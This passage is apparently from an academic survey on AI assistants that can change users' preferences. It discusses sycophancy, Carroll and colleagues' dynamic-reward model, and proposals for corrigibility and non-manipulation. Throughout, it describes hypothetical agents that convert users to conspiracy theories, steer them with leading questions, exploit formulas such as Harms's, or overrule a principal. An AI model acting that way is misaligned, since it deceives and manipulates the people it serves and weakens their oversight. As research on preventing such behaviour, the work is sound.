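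Researchers call this eagerness to agree sycophancy, and several have since studied its causes. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) concerns the role of training on human feedback, and *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) traces sycophancy from the data behind that training to models that adapt to individual users. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025), Batzner, Stocker and colleagues object that sycophancy research has left out the human in the loop. The same objection applies to clarification methods that rely on simulated users.

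A sycophantic model moves towards the user's view, whereas a leading question moves the user towards an answer that suits the model. Both can raise approval, and they could easily occur in the same conversation. Suppose Prince replies to an open question with "I don't know, maybe a tidy?" A Cora trained to please might tell him that tidying is a lovely idea and fetch her duster. Her praise would strengthen a half-formed thought, and she would skip the follow-up question that might have revealed how tired he was of the walls. OpenAI's account concerns flattery and bad advice, not requests for clarification, so the booking task is more direct evidence that a model can learn to steer users with its questions.

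## Whose preferences count when the agent can change them

When Williams and colleagues trained a model on user ratings, it learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking, and the simulated users who then tried smoking were pleased. Whether the model served them well depends on whether it is judged by their preferences from before the conversation or after it.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a 2024 paper by Micah Carroll, Davis Foote and three colleagues, opens with an example. Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The assistant has to follow one instruction or the other. If its designers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, it can also soothe her worries about her health until she eats badly without guilt.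 She would then be truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

### A model in which the person changes

The usual model of an agent's decisions, a Markov decision process, has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues replace it with a Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process (DR-MDP), which has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world;
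- Θ, the possible states of mind of the person;
- *A*, the actions open to the agent;
- *T*(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action *a* turns world *s* and state of mind θ into world s′ and state of mind θ′;
- *R*_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to that event.

In Prince's house, *s* includes the condition of the walls and θ includes whether he cares about them. A question can change θ without changing *s*.

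A person in one state of mind can evaluate events that happen while they are in another. On Thursday, Prince has opinions about what Cora should do when he is drunk on Friday, and by Friday his opinions may be different. If some policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have, the agent can follow it. If no such policy exists, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous, because somebody has to decide which of the person's evaluations should count.

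In the model, θ covers anything that affects a person's evaluations, including beliefs and moods. It therefore combines what Prince expects (P) with what he would like (R), which the opening section kept apart. Telling him about the damp in his walls could count as changing his reward function. Carroll and colleagues would rather treat changes of belief separately, but they doubt that present methods of learning rewards can distinguish them from changes in what a person wants.

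To tell whether an agent influenced someone, we need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare against the null policy, under which the agent does nothing. The person's preferences then follow their natural course, a sequence of reward functions θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on. Chance plays a part, so the natural course is a probability distribution over sequences. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. An objective creates an incentive to influence if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person.

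Under this definition, an agent can have an incentive to change what people want even if it gains nothing from the change. Suppose designers reward an agent only for acting as randomly as possible, and its random behaviour happens to alter people's preferences. Everitt and colleagues would not call that an incentive, because the change brings the agent no reward. Carroll and colleagues do, because anyone who successfully trains the agent to act randomly will also get the influence. A change can also be "natural" in the sense used here and still be bad, since a person left alone may drift into an addiction.

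### Bob and Diana

In the paper's main example, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Doing nothing lets him go back to his old self. He scores the two actions like this:

| | AI shows conspiracy theories | AI does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is now | −100 | 10 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 100 | −100 |

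Suppose the agent adds up the scores Bob gives at each step, using the preferences he has at that step. Over one step, doing nothing earns 10 and showing him conspiracy theories earns −100. Over two steps, doing nothing earns 20, while showing him the theories twice earns −100 + 100 = 0. Over three, the totals are 30 and −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, and each further step adds 90 to the gap. An agent that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore change his preferences at once and keep showing him conspiracy theories, although he hates them at first.

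No policy is best for both present Bob and the converted Bob. Present Bob values three steps of conspiracy theories at −300 and three quiet steps at 30, while the converted Bob values them at 300 and −300.

Carroll and colleagues argue that present Bob would be voting strategically if he lowered his score for the first step from −100 to outweigh all the later ones. One might think his dread of becoming a conspiracy theorist justifies a lower score. But if he may lower his score to get his way, the converted Bob may raise his, and the two could go on outbidding each other forever.

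The same numbers can describe a more welcome change. Diana is on her sofa, tired and scrolling through bad news. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energized, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Energized Diana scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would say that the trainer should nudge Diana and that the other system should leave Bob alone. But a rule based only on the states, actions and scores gives the same answer in both cases, so it must get one of them wrong.

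Carroll and colleagues allow that nudging may be wrong, since Diana may have good reason to want to be left in peace. They argue that designers of a general-purpose agent have to choose one rule and hope that it works in situations they never considered. A fuller description would separate the cases, for instance by recording that conspiracy theories tend to be false, but designers can't list every detail of this kind in advance.

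### Eight objectives

The paper compares eight such rules, and several of them go wrong in the case of a third character, Derek. His greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lived as a poet, he would dislike the life. Carroll and colleagues adapted the case from the philosopher Derek Parfit's 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*.

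The table shows what the best policy does under each objective when Bob and Derek start as described and the agent plans at least three steps ahead (except under the myopic objective). Diana's trainer always acts as Bob's system does.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
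| Initial reward | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | The person he would have become anyway | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if his preferences take their natural course | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
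| Privileged reward | One chosen version of the person (here, the original) | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Real-time reward is appealing because the person living through a moment seems the best judge of it. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to maximizing it. Besides converting Bob, maximizing real-time reward can lead an agent to do what no version of the person wants. Suppose someone gives 5 points when the agent does nothing and 0 when it influences him. Once influenced, he is easier to please and gives 25 and 20 for the same actions. Both versions of him prefer to be left alone. Over three steps, leaving him alone earns 15, while influencing him twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Adding up the points assumes that they are comparable between the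 two versions, so making him easier to please counts as a benefit.

The argument for final reward is that people often judge things better in hindsight. Ordinary RLHF resembles it, because annotators score a reply after reading it. But final reward gives no weight to the preferences a person held earlier. An agent with this objective converts Bob even if it has only one step, since the converted Bob scores that step 100. It encourages Derek to keep writing poetry until the last moment, then stops, so that he goes back to admiring poets and approves of his years of writing.

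If only the person's initial scores count, the agent gains nothing by changing them. Designers come close to this objective when they learn a reward function first and then train an agent on it. One problem is lock-in, where the agent keeps the person from changing. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the agent learns what he wants, it will keep him believing, and will convert him again if he drifts away. A therapy chatbot that learned its goal from a client with unhealthy patterns of thought would encourage those patterns, even if he was about to question them.

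Derek's case also shows that the expectation is wrong. At the start he gives his highest scores to a life of poetry, so an agent that serves those scores makes him a poet, and living as a poet turns him against poetry. His change of mind is a side effect of getting what he asked for, not something the agent aims at. From then on he scores his life at −10 per step, and the example could use any lower number, so the outcome can be arbitrarily bad.

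Natural-shifts reward avoids lock-in by judging each step with the preferences the person would probably have had by then without the agent. But it gives no credit for helping someone grow in ways he wouldn't have managed alone. It also doesn't protect Derek, because his ambition would have lasted if nobody had acted on it. The constrained objective allows only policies that leave the natural course of a person's preferences unchanged. In many settings this allows only inaction, and it would defeat the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

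Under privileged reward, designers choose which version of the person to trust, such as an idealized one with full information and plenty of time to reflect. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) points out that these conditions are meta-preferences, or preferences about which preferences should take priority. Someone might rather trust his gut than an endlessly reflective version of himself. Designers therefore have to ask him what he counts as ideal before they can describe his idealized version. As in Derek's case, serving any single version of a person can turn him into a different one.

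The eighth objective is Carroll and colleagues' own. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(null policy) for every θ in Θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score according to θ. In words, no version of the person may be worse off than if the agent had done nothing. From the policies that pass, the agent picks one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This permits some influence. Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI can convince him to do either. The cook, the teacher and the undecided Taylor all agree that staying stuck is worst, so the agent may push him either way. The rule doesn't tell it which.

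When the versions of a person disagree more sharply, the rule often requires the agent to do nothing. Tired Diana's objection is enough to forbid the nudge. Every version the person could become also has a veto, including versions that only manipulation would produce. If the agent could shield Bob from other people's conspiracy theories, the conspiracy theorist he might have become could object.

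### Planning further ahead, or less far

Converting Bob benefits the agent only from the third step, so a designer might limit the agent to planning one or two steps ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, a short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps and leaves less time for the gains from influence to exceed its losses. But it can also hide the harm that influence does later.

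Clickbait shows the third effect. Suppose a reader rates a real news story 4 and a clickbait headline 5, but clickbait leaves him so disillusioned that he rates the next item only 1. An agent that plans one step ahead picks clickbait. Over two steps, opening with clickbait earns 5 + 1 = 6, while opening with news earns at least 4 + 4 = 8, so an agent that plans two steps ahead opens with news. It still gains a point by finishing with clickbait if nothing comes afterwards. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to get rid of clickbait.

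A longer horizon can make other kinds of influence worthwhile, such as getting users addicted. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for agents that maximize real-time reward. Suppose a person has two possible reward functions, and the agent can move him from the first to the second but he can't go back. If his average reward per step after the change is higher than the agent could ever achieve without it, then changing him is the best policy for any sufficiently long horizon. This holds even if the change loses a lot of reward at first, because the gain at every later step eventually outweighs that one-time loss.

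There may be no safe horizon length in between. In one of the paper's examples, influence loses 10 points on each of the first two steps, then earns 9 on the third and one fewer on each step after that, while doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence is the better policy only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. An agent may also have a longer horizon than its designers think. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose one video at a time, but it based each choice on the predicted length of the whole viewing session. Carroll and colleagues show that if a company keeps retraining such a system on its own results, and the system's predictions are accurate enough, it ends up behaving like one that plans over the whole session.

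### Choosing for changing selves

Philosophers usually discuss this problem as it arises for a person making decisions about his own life. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, argued that what makes someone the same person over time is psychological and physical continuity, which comes in degrees. When the connection between an earlier and a later self is weak, the earlier self's commitments are less binding on the later one. On this view, Alice's assistant should give her ban on fast food more weight after a week than after thirty years. But an agent that can change people can also weaken the connection, and if it changed Alice enough, it could argue that her old instructions no longer bound anyone.

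L. A. Paul calls experiences that change a person's values personally transformative, and has argued that there is no rational basis for choosing whether to have one. Becoming a parent is the standard example. Someone who values his freedom now may later love his child so much that he can't imagine preferring anything else, and there seems to be no reason to decide by one set of values rather than the other.

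Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, thinks a person can choose rationally by treating their past, present and future selves as a group and taking a weighted average of what those selves want. In his example, Aneri must choose between the police and a job in conservation. She currently values self-direction slightly more than the police would allow, but she expects police work to teach her to value conformity. To use invented numbers, suppose she would score conservation at 10 whichever job she takes. She scores police work at 4 now and would score it at 11 after joining. If her present self has weight *w* and her future self has weight 1 − *w*, police work is worth 4*w* + 11(1 − *w*), which is more than 10 only if *w* is below one-seventh.

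An agent could use the same sum on its principal's behalf. The sum would become initial reward if the present self had all the weight and final reward if the last self did, so other weights allow compromises between the two. But the mathematics doesn't determine the weights, and the selves must score things on a common scale. Carroll and colleagues add that a person who reconsiders his weights at every decision may make plans and then abandon them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) objects to dividing a life into time-slices at all, because this ignores the practical unity that makes someone a person. An agent also faces a difficulty that Aneri doesn't, since any weight on future selves gives it a reason to produce selves who are easy to please.

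Philosophers debating nudges have considered a situation closer to the agent's. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the people it affects would judge themselves better off afterwards, given full information and clear heads. Paul and Sunstein found a flaw in this test. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) explains the flaw with the example of a man who prefers not to have children. The government nudges him into adopting a child, whom he comes to love, and he is glad of the nudge. The nudge therefore passes the test, even though it served an end he didn't have when he was nudged and gave him a new one.

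An obvious repair is to require the person's approval both before and after the change. That rules out the adoption nudge, and it would stop an agent from converting Bob or the trainer from nudging Diana. Unambiguous desirability extends the same idea to long series of actions. Pettigrew doesn't think the simple repair is enough, and applies the test to a person's overall utility, which gives some weight to what their other selves want. This could let tired Diana approve of the nudge, if she gives her energized self enough weight.

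People will regret some choices whichever option they take. In an example from Pettigrew, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel that would meet her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, so she would then wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had. An assistant that looked to her later judgement for guidance would find that she regretted either choice.

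The philosophical work gives an agent good reasons to distrust gratitude that the agent has caused, but no agreed way to weigh a person's earlier self against a later one. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable assistants are possible, since people help friends whose wants are changing without having a theory of changing selves.

### Governing how preferences form

Another of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, takes everything seriously and would like to take things slightly less seriously. He has a preference about how his preferences should change. A DR-MDP can't express this directly, because its reward functions score events in the world, not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation.

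Kanwal and Tran build their proposal around such limits. They accept the DR-MDP's treatment of changing preferences, but argue that a rule that always permits doing nothing would often recommend it. Since the systems people use will shape their preferences anyway, Kanwal and Tran would rather govern that influence than forbid it. Their model keeps beliefs separate from preferences, and divides preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, identity and values. It also separates the agent's action from how it presents information, frames options or asks for input. The agent chooses the action, and designers are responsible for the presentation. That division is hard to apply to Cora because she makes up her own questions.

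The agent then tries to improve the person's well-being, as best it can estimate it, within five limits:

- Inner coherence: it must not set the layers of someone's preferences too much against each other, for instance by pushing him to earn more for his family until he never sees them.
- Reflective endorsement: the person should not much regret the course of events when he looks back.
- Bounded influence: it must not move his preferences too far or too fast.
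- Epistemic integrity: factual errors behind his preferences must not grow on average.
- Empowerment under uncertainty: the less sure it is of what he wants, the more it must keep his options open.

The limit on influence uses the distance

Δ(t) = d(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

between his expected preferences under the agent's policy π and under a baseline policy π₀. The distance must stay below a cap at every step, and its sum must stay within a budget. The baseline doesn't have to be inaction. For a teaching system it could be what a human tutor would do.

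These limits depend on one another. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, since a converted Bob would look back with approval. The limits on influence and on factual error would have to protect him. The formula for influence also has a gap, because it compares averages. Suppose Cora's question leaves Prince devoted to either warm rooms or calm ones, with equal probability, when he would otherwise have had no view. If the two changes are equal and opposite, his expected preferences stay the same and the distance is zero. An unriggable learning process has the same gap. Carroll and colleagues' definition would detect the influence, because it compares whole distributions.

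Kanwal and Tran admit that inaction is the wrong baseline for people whose preferences already reflect addiction or discrimination, and that these people may need intervention to regain control of their lives. Kanwal and Tran report no experiments and leave the distance, the caps and the budget for others to settle, so their proposal is a framework for stating limits, and an agent can't yet use it to decide what to do.

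Other recent work looks at how a preference changes, which the scores for Bob and Diana leave out. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose judgements about who should receive a donated kidney change over time. It suggests following a later judgement if the person reached it by forming a considered view, and discounting it if he had stopped weighing all the information. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an assistant can serve someone's stated goal while gradually narrowing his ability to revise it. It therefore considers both whether he got what he seems to want and whether he can still refuse, leave or change his goals.

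*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) distinguishes steering what a user does from shaping what the user will later prefer. It represents the user's updated preferences as a separate variable, so an auditor could in principle treat the two as different interventions. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models populations rather than single users. It examines how aligning AI closely with people's values interacts with changing circumstances and the shape of their social networks.

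### Prince and the paint

Suppose Prince has no view on paint until Cora asks him about it, and Cora has time for only one job. Before she asks, he would score a tidied house 10 and a painted one 0. Afterwards, he would score a tidied house 3 and a painted one 12. He would score an untouched house 0 either way, and the question itself scores 0.

Under real-time or final reward, Cora asks about the walls and then paints them, for 12 points instead of 10. Under initial reward, she tidies and never mentions paint. Under myopic reward, she also tidies, and she would ask him a clarifying question only if the question itself pleased him, because the benefit of asking comes later. Under natural-shifts reward, the better choice depends on the chance *p* that he would have noticed the walls by himself. Tidying is then worth 10(1 − *p*) + 3*p* and painting 12*p*, so she should paint if *p* is above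 about 53%. The constrained objective lets her tidy only if tidying wouldn't make him notice the walls.

Unambiguous desirability is usually too strict, but here it permits too much. Both versions of Prince like a tidied or painted house at least as much as an untouched one. Tidying is better for the Prince she hasn't asked and painting is better for the Prince she has, so the rule allows either. If the Prince she hasn't asked gave painting −1 instead of 0, the rule would forbid painting.

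Much therefore depends on a score for paint that Prince doesn't have yet. Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function at a given moment as whatever the best available learning method would find if applied then. The obvious method for Prince is to ask him, but asking turns him into the second Prince. Cora's designers supplied the score of 0. If they had supplied 11, painting would have been the right choice under initial reward.

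The problem remains even if the designers trust only the Prince who has thought carefully about his walls, because whatever starts him thinking may affect what he decides. He might want fresh paint after carefully considering "Which walls are you tired of?" but leave the walls as they are after giving equal thought to "Are you happy with the walls?"

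## Requirements not to manipulate, and the difficulty of defining manipulation

If even careful thought depends on the question that prompts it, designers might forbid Cora to manipulate Prince. Researchers have tried to write that rule by removing her stake in his answers, measuring how far she moves his values, appealing to what he would conclude after ideal reflection, and leaving the judgement to him.

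### Giving the agent no stake in the answer

An agent that gains nothing from getting one answer rather than another has no reason to push for either. Armstrong described an "indifferent" agent of this kind in his 2015 work on motivated value selection. In 2017, he and Xavier O'Rourke collected several ways of building one, which they called indifference methods.

One method compensates the agent whenever its goal changes. If Prince's reply switches Cora from reward function R to R′, she receives an extra

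C = V_R(h) − V_R′(h)

where V_R(h) is what she expected to earn under the old goal at that point and V_R′(h) is what she expects to earn under the new one. In the rigging example, she could score 10 at tidying and only 4 at painting, so she gained by asking about clutter. Suppose tidying is her goal until Prince says otherwise. The reply "paint" now brings her 6 points of compensation. The clutter question is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (4 + 6) = 10, the wall question is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × (4 + 6) = 10, and she no longer cares which she asks.

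She also no longer has a reason to ask. She earns 10 even if she tidies without asking, so she will skip the question if it lowers her score by even a tenth of a point. Her designers would have to give her a separate reason to consult Prince, such as a rule that she must ask before starting.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe "effective disbelief", in which an agent plans as though some event will never happen. If Cora plans as though Prince will never mention paint, she won't try to stop him from mentioning it. But she also won't prepare for it, and may throw out the brushes on the first morning.

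Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a more selective method in 2022, called path-specific objectives. Cora's question can raise her score along two causal paths. It can help her learn what Prince wants so that she does the right job, or it can change what he wants to match the job she does. Designers mark his taste as a "delicate" part of the world and reward her only for effects that don't pass through it. They calculate those effects by scoring her work against the taste he would have had under some baseline policy, much as in counterfactual reward learning.

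This removes the advantage of the leading question. Among the ten principals who have no view about the house until Cora asks, "Shall I just give the place a good tidy?" persuades three to choose tidying over paint. With the plain question as the baseline, those three still count as wanting paint, so tidying for them scores nothing. The leading question's score drops from 8.8 to 5.8, below the plain question's 7, so Cora asks the plain question.

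A path-specific objective takes away her reason to change Prince's taste, but she can still change it by accident. The method therefore works best for things that stay the same unless someone tries to change them. A taste Prince has held for years might be that stable, but one he is forming as he speaks probably isn't.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) raises an objection to any version of this approach. Byrnes works on how to give safe motives to "brain-like" AI, which would work on principles similar to the human brain's, and he offers no opinion on language models. He thinks the no-stake idea fits people's intuitions well, but that the most important job for advanced AI is to discover new truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to people. To explain something new and unintuitive, a teacher has to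 notice where the listener is confused and keep looking for clearer explanations. A teacher who didn't care whether anyone understood would do this badly. An agent that tries to change people's beliefs is also, to some extent, trying to change what they want, because what people want depends on what they believe.

A commenter on Byrnes's post suggested that the agent could care whether people fully understand its evidence and arguments, but not what they conclude. Another suggestion would let an agent influence beliefs only in certain permitted ways. For example, it could answer a question without considering what the person will do with the answer, and if it feared the person would make a bad decision, it could say so openly instead of slanting the discussion.

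These replies seem right for the damp in Prince's walls. Cora can make sure he understands the damp and the cheap treatment for it, and leave the decision to him. The replies help less when she asks whether he would like the house to feel warm or calm, because there is no body of evidence for him to understand. Caring about understanding also doesn't make an agent reliable, since, as another commenter pointed out, a sincere conspiracy theorist works hard to help his listeners understand too.

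### Penalizing changes in values

Designers could instead allow Cora a stake in Prince's answers and penalize her for changing his values. Harms proposed a formula for this in 2024:

corrigibility(π) = empowerment(π) × sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀))

V stands for the principal's values, π for the agent's policy, and π₀ for the null policy, under which the agent does nothing. The function sim compares the probability distribution over V under π with the one under π₀. It equals 1 if the two distributions are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Empowerment is how much more power the principal has under π than under π₀.

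The similarity term is there because an agent that cared only about empowerment would rewrite its principal's values whenever that gave the principal more power. Jacob Cannell has argued that empowerment is almost all that safe AI needs, but he accepts in a comment on Byrnes's post that manipulating people might sometimes be the best way to increase their long-term potential.

To show how he measures power, Harms imagines Queen Alice ordering dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, she gives pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders pizza 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other dishes 15% of the time. Dinner is worth 44.5 to her on average. If her orders came from somebody with random tastes, dinner would be worth her average score for the three dishes, about 13. The difference, about 31, is her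 power over dinner. If the servants always bring what she orders, dinner is worth 70 and her power rises to about 57.

Suppose the servants ignore Alice's orders, read her body language and always bring her favourite. She eats pizza every night, but Harms wants her power to be zero, because her orders make no difference. His formula achieves this by pairing her with an imaginary stranger whose tastes are random. It takes the value to Alice of the dinner she would get from her own order and the stranger's body language, and subtracts the value to her of the dinner she would get if both the order and the body language were the stranger's. Servants who look only at body language serve the same dinner in both cases, so the difference is zero.

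Suppose the null policy leaves Alice with the clumsy servants, and an agent replaces them with perfect ones. If the agent leaves her tastes alone, it scores about 26 × 1 = 26. If it also talks her into liking broccoli, and similarity falls to 0.5, it scores 13. The formula penalizes changing her but doesn't rule it out. An agent that could raise her power by 60 while halving the similarity would score 30, more than the 26 it would get by leaving her tastes alone.

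Harms called the formula "assuredly wrong" when he published it. It discourages an agent from changing people's values even in ways they would welcome, such as talking about the history of philosophy. An agent might even brainwash its principal into forgetting what he had learned from it.

The null policy can also be a bad standard. If a cult would have recruited Prince in Cora's absence, then Prince is a cult member in the baseline, and protecting him lowers her score. When a critic raised this problem, Harms agreed and added that Cora couldn't even give Prince the means to protect himself, and that in the extreme case she would have to recruit him into the cult herself.

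To fix this, he suggests comparing values over a single moment. Suppose that every minute a quantum coin has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of making the agent do nothing. The agent compares its principal's values now with what they would be if the coin had just made it do nothing. One idle minute would hardly change Prince, so the comparison no longer includes years with the cult, and Cora could build him a fortress against the cult if he asked.

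The repair can miss gradual manipulation, because each minute's baseline is Prince as Cora has already changed him. If she shifts his taste very slightly every minute, no single comparison will show much, even though he may change greatly over time. Harms suggested exploring an additional, weaker penalty for manipulating past and future versions of the principal.

Byrnes thought that Harms had understated how bad the penalty was, since plain facts can change what a person wants. Harms replied in the comments that he meant terminal values, the things a person wants for their own sake. The agent may tell someone that the shop is closed, which changes their plan to go there, but it shouldn't change how much they care about pigs by telling them intense stories about pigs suffering. This is the distinction between P and R from the opening section. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated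 the problem, though he still has no idea how to build such an abstract distinction into a brain-like AI.

The pig example also shows a drawback of the rule. The stories might be true, and many people would rather hear them than stay indifferent because an assistant withheld them.

In 2025 Harms retracted the power half of the formula because of a different and much worse flaw. Everything after the minus sign counts against the score, so an agent does better if the stranger's dinner, ordered by the stranger, is as bad as possible for Alice. Servants who can read both orders and body language can often tell when the order is the stranger's, because the two usually agree when both come from the stranger and clash when the order comes from Alice and the body language from a stranger. The servants can therefore obey every order that clashes with the body language and ruin every dinner when the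 two agree.

Suppose they can burn a dinner so badly that anybody would score it −100. Under the formula, this scheme raises Alice's power from 57 to 102. But the real Alice's orders agree with her own body language nine times out of ten, and each time she gets a burnt dinner. Harms realized that a powerful AI following his formula would have reason to treat the whole universe this way. He considered deleting the part after the minus sign, but worried that an agent given an ambiguous instruction might then gather power until its principal clarified the instruction. He now recommends keeping the formula only as a warning.

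He still thinks corrigibility is a good target. Even in 2024 he had more faith in training an agent on well-chosen examples of corrigible behaviour than on an equation. But his critic pointed out that whoever chooses the examples could easily mix several different ideas of what "don't manipulate" means.

### What a person would conclude after ideal reflection

Neither version of the null-policy comparison distinguishes a philosophy lesson from a recruiting speech. Byrnes considers a baseline that could, which is what Prince would conclude if he had unlimited time to think in good conditions. By this standard, Cora counsels Prince if she moves him towards those conclusions and manipulates him if she moves him away from them. Eliezer Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004) applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster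 and were more the people they wished to be.

Byrnes doubts that ideal reflection has a definite result. A person with infinite time might go mad, and even one who stayed sane might not arrive at true beliefs. The proposal also fits badly with corrigibility. If Cora were confident that an ideally reflective Prince would want bare white walls, she would have grounds to overrule the actual Prince, who has just asked for green.

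The Alignment Research Center (ARC) sketched a way to avoid relying on one ideal self in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. A commenter on Byrnes's post, who warns that he may have misunderstood the proposal, says that the AI considers every action it could take and the future self each would produce, and takes an action only if those future selves would approve of it on the whole. In his description, each future self can also ask an honest AI what happened in the other possible futures.

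Suppose an AI could show someone an advertisement so persuasive that he would want the world filled with paperclips. The version of him who sees it approves, but nearly all the other versions, who never saw it, learn that it filled the world with paperclips and hate the result. The AI therefore doesn't show it.

The result depends on how designers weight the possible actions. The commenter imagines one powerful experience that would move a person a full point towards preferring cats to dogs, and no experience that would move him the other way. The average moves by half a point if half of his future selves have had the experience, and by some other amount if designers count the actions differently.

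This is still an improvement on asking only the person the agent has influenced. A version of Prince who loves calm rooms because of Cora's question would be outnumbered by all the versions she might have asked something else. But many of them would have no opinion about calm rooms, so the method needs a way to count people who don't know what they think.

### Leaving the judgement to the person

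Prince could skip the definitions and tell Cora not to influence him in any way he would call manipulation, and to report doubtful cases. A commenter on Byrnes's post defends this approach with the example of an AI that is fond of pink ponies. The AI admits it keeps describing possible futures in ways that make ponies sound wonderful, and its user can either accept this or tell it to stop. The user may not get exactly the future he would have chosen, but as long as the AI answers honestly, he has many chances to steer away from one he dislikes.

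Another commenter objected that the user who makes these decisions may judge differently than he did when he set up the arrangement. An AI that wanted ponies badly enough could look for influences that he would have rejected beforehand but never recognizes as manipulation. It could also arrange for him not to ask the awkward question, or for someone else to ask it. The defender answered that an AI that truly wanted not to manipulate him wouldn't look for ways around his standards. That may be so, but designers would have to give the AI that desire and make it stronger than any desire for ponies.

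*When the AI closes a door it opens a window* describes a stark form of the objection. In its example, two manipulative actions lead to opposite states of the world, and the human then endorses whichever state results as the best. His approval therefore can't show which action was right.

Manipulation of this kind can be unintentional and slow. Byrnes imagines an AI that wants people to feel pleasure and also wants to respect social norms. Over many years, it might shift the norms without intending to, until they allowed it to keep everyone on drugs. He isn't sure how likely this is, but he doesn't trust human approval to prevent it, because approval would shift with the norms.

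Byrnes suggests judging an influence in advance, since a brainwashed person is happy afterwards to have been brainwashed. Abram Demski, in a comment on the same post, builds on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Ordinarily, if someone knew what he would believe tomorrow, he would have reason to believe it today. There are exceptions, such as when he expects to be drunk or deceived. Demski calls a way of changing someone's mind legitimate if the person would now defer to the opinions it will produce. Many people refuse heroin although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't regard that change as legitimate. Prince might likewise defer to the opinion he will hold after a week with paint samples on the wall, but not to the one he would hold after an hour with a paint salesman. Demski presents this as useful vocabulary and expects a full account of legitimacy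 to be as complicated as human values.

Judging in advance works well for dramatic cases like heroin or the drug Cora considered slipping to Prince. It works less well for small cases, because nobody thinks to forbid a question like "Which walls are you tired of?" Consent also covers only what a person can foresee. One commenter observed that some people who agree to therapy or coaching later feel that the therapist or coach manipulated them.

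Harms adds that wanting to change is different from asking for it. He imagines wishing on Monday that he would want to exercise on Tuesday, but not trusting an AI to rearrange his neurons. In his view, a corrigible AI should leave his neurons alone even if his mistrust is unjustified, and act only on his instructions.

### Explanation, manipulation and merely asking

Each of these requirements assumes that manipulating people differs from helping them understand. Armstrong (2019), in *How much can value learning be disentangled*, argues that no sharp boundary separates the two. A well-meaning AI that wants to tell someone something important will simplify, leave out details, stress what helps and play down what might confuse. A manipulator does all of this too. Requiring the AI to be truthful doesn't help, because it could manipulate someone while telling the whole truth, by choosing the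 order in which it presents the facts.

The only remaining difference Armstrong sees is whether the listener ends up understanding the situation better. But understanding is hard to measure, and rewarding an AI for producing it gives the AI a reason to aim at a particular state of mind, which is what designers wanted to avoid. Armstrong thinks they can still reduce manipulation by banning extreme practices and by giving the AI values close to its principal's, so that it has less need to manipulate. Both measures require designers to put some human values into the AI first, so a ban on manipulation doesn't let them avoid that work.

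David Krueger, whose question had prompted the post, replied that it shows only that simple definitions fail, and that a better one might exist. He also showed that manipulation can leave someone with a better understanding of the world. Suppose a gambler believes that one slot machine pays 1 on average and another pays 2, when they really pay 1/2 and 2/3. He plays the second, which is the better choice. Somebody then gives him enough honest evidence to learn what the second machine really pays, but no evidence about the first. His beliefs are now more accurate, but he switches to the first machine, which he still thinks pays 1, and wins less. Krueger would call this manipulation if the informant did it on purpose.

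Another commenter pointed out that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough, and suggested defining what counts as a good explanation and permitting only that, much as security engineers block every program that isn't on an approved list. Armstrong answered that explanation can probably be defined, but he isn't confident that explanation without manipulation can be. Education also tends to change people's values, for instance by making them more individualistic and less attached to tradition. He likes most of these changes, but he understands why some religious groups see secular schooling as indoctrination, and deciding who is right requires a value judgment.

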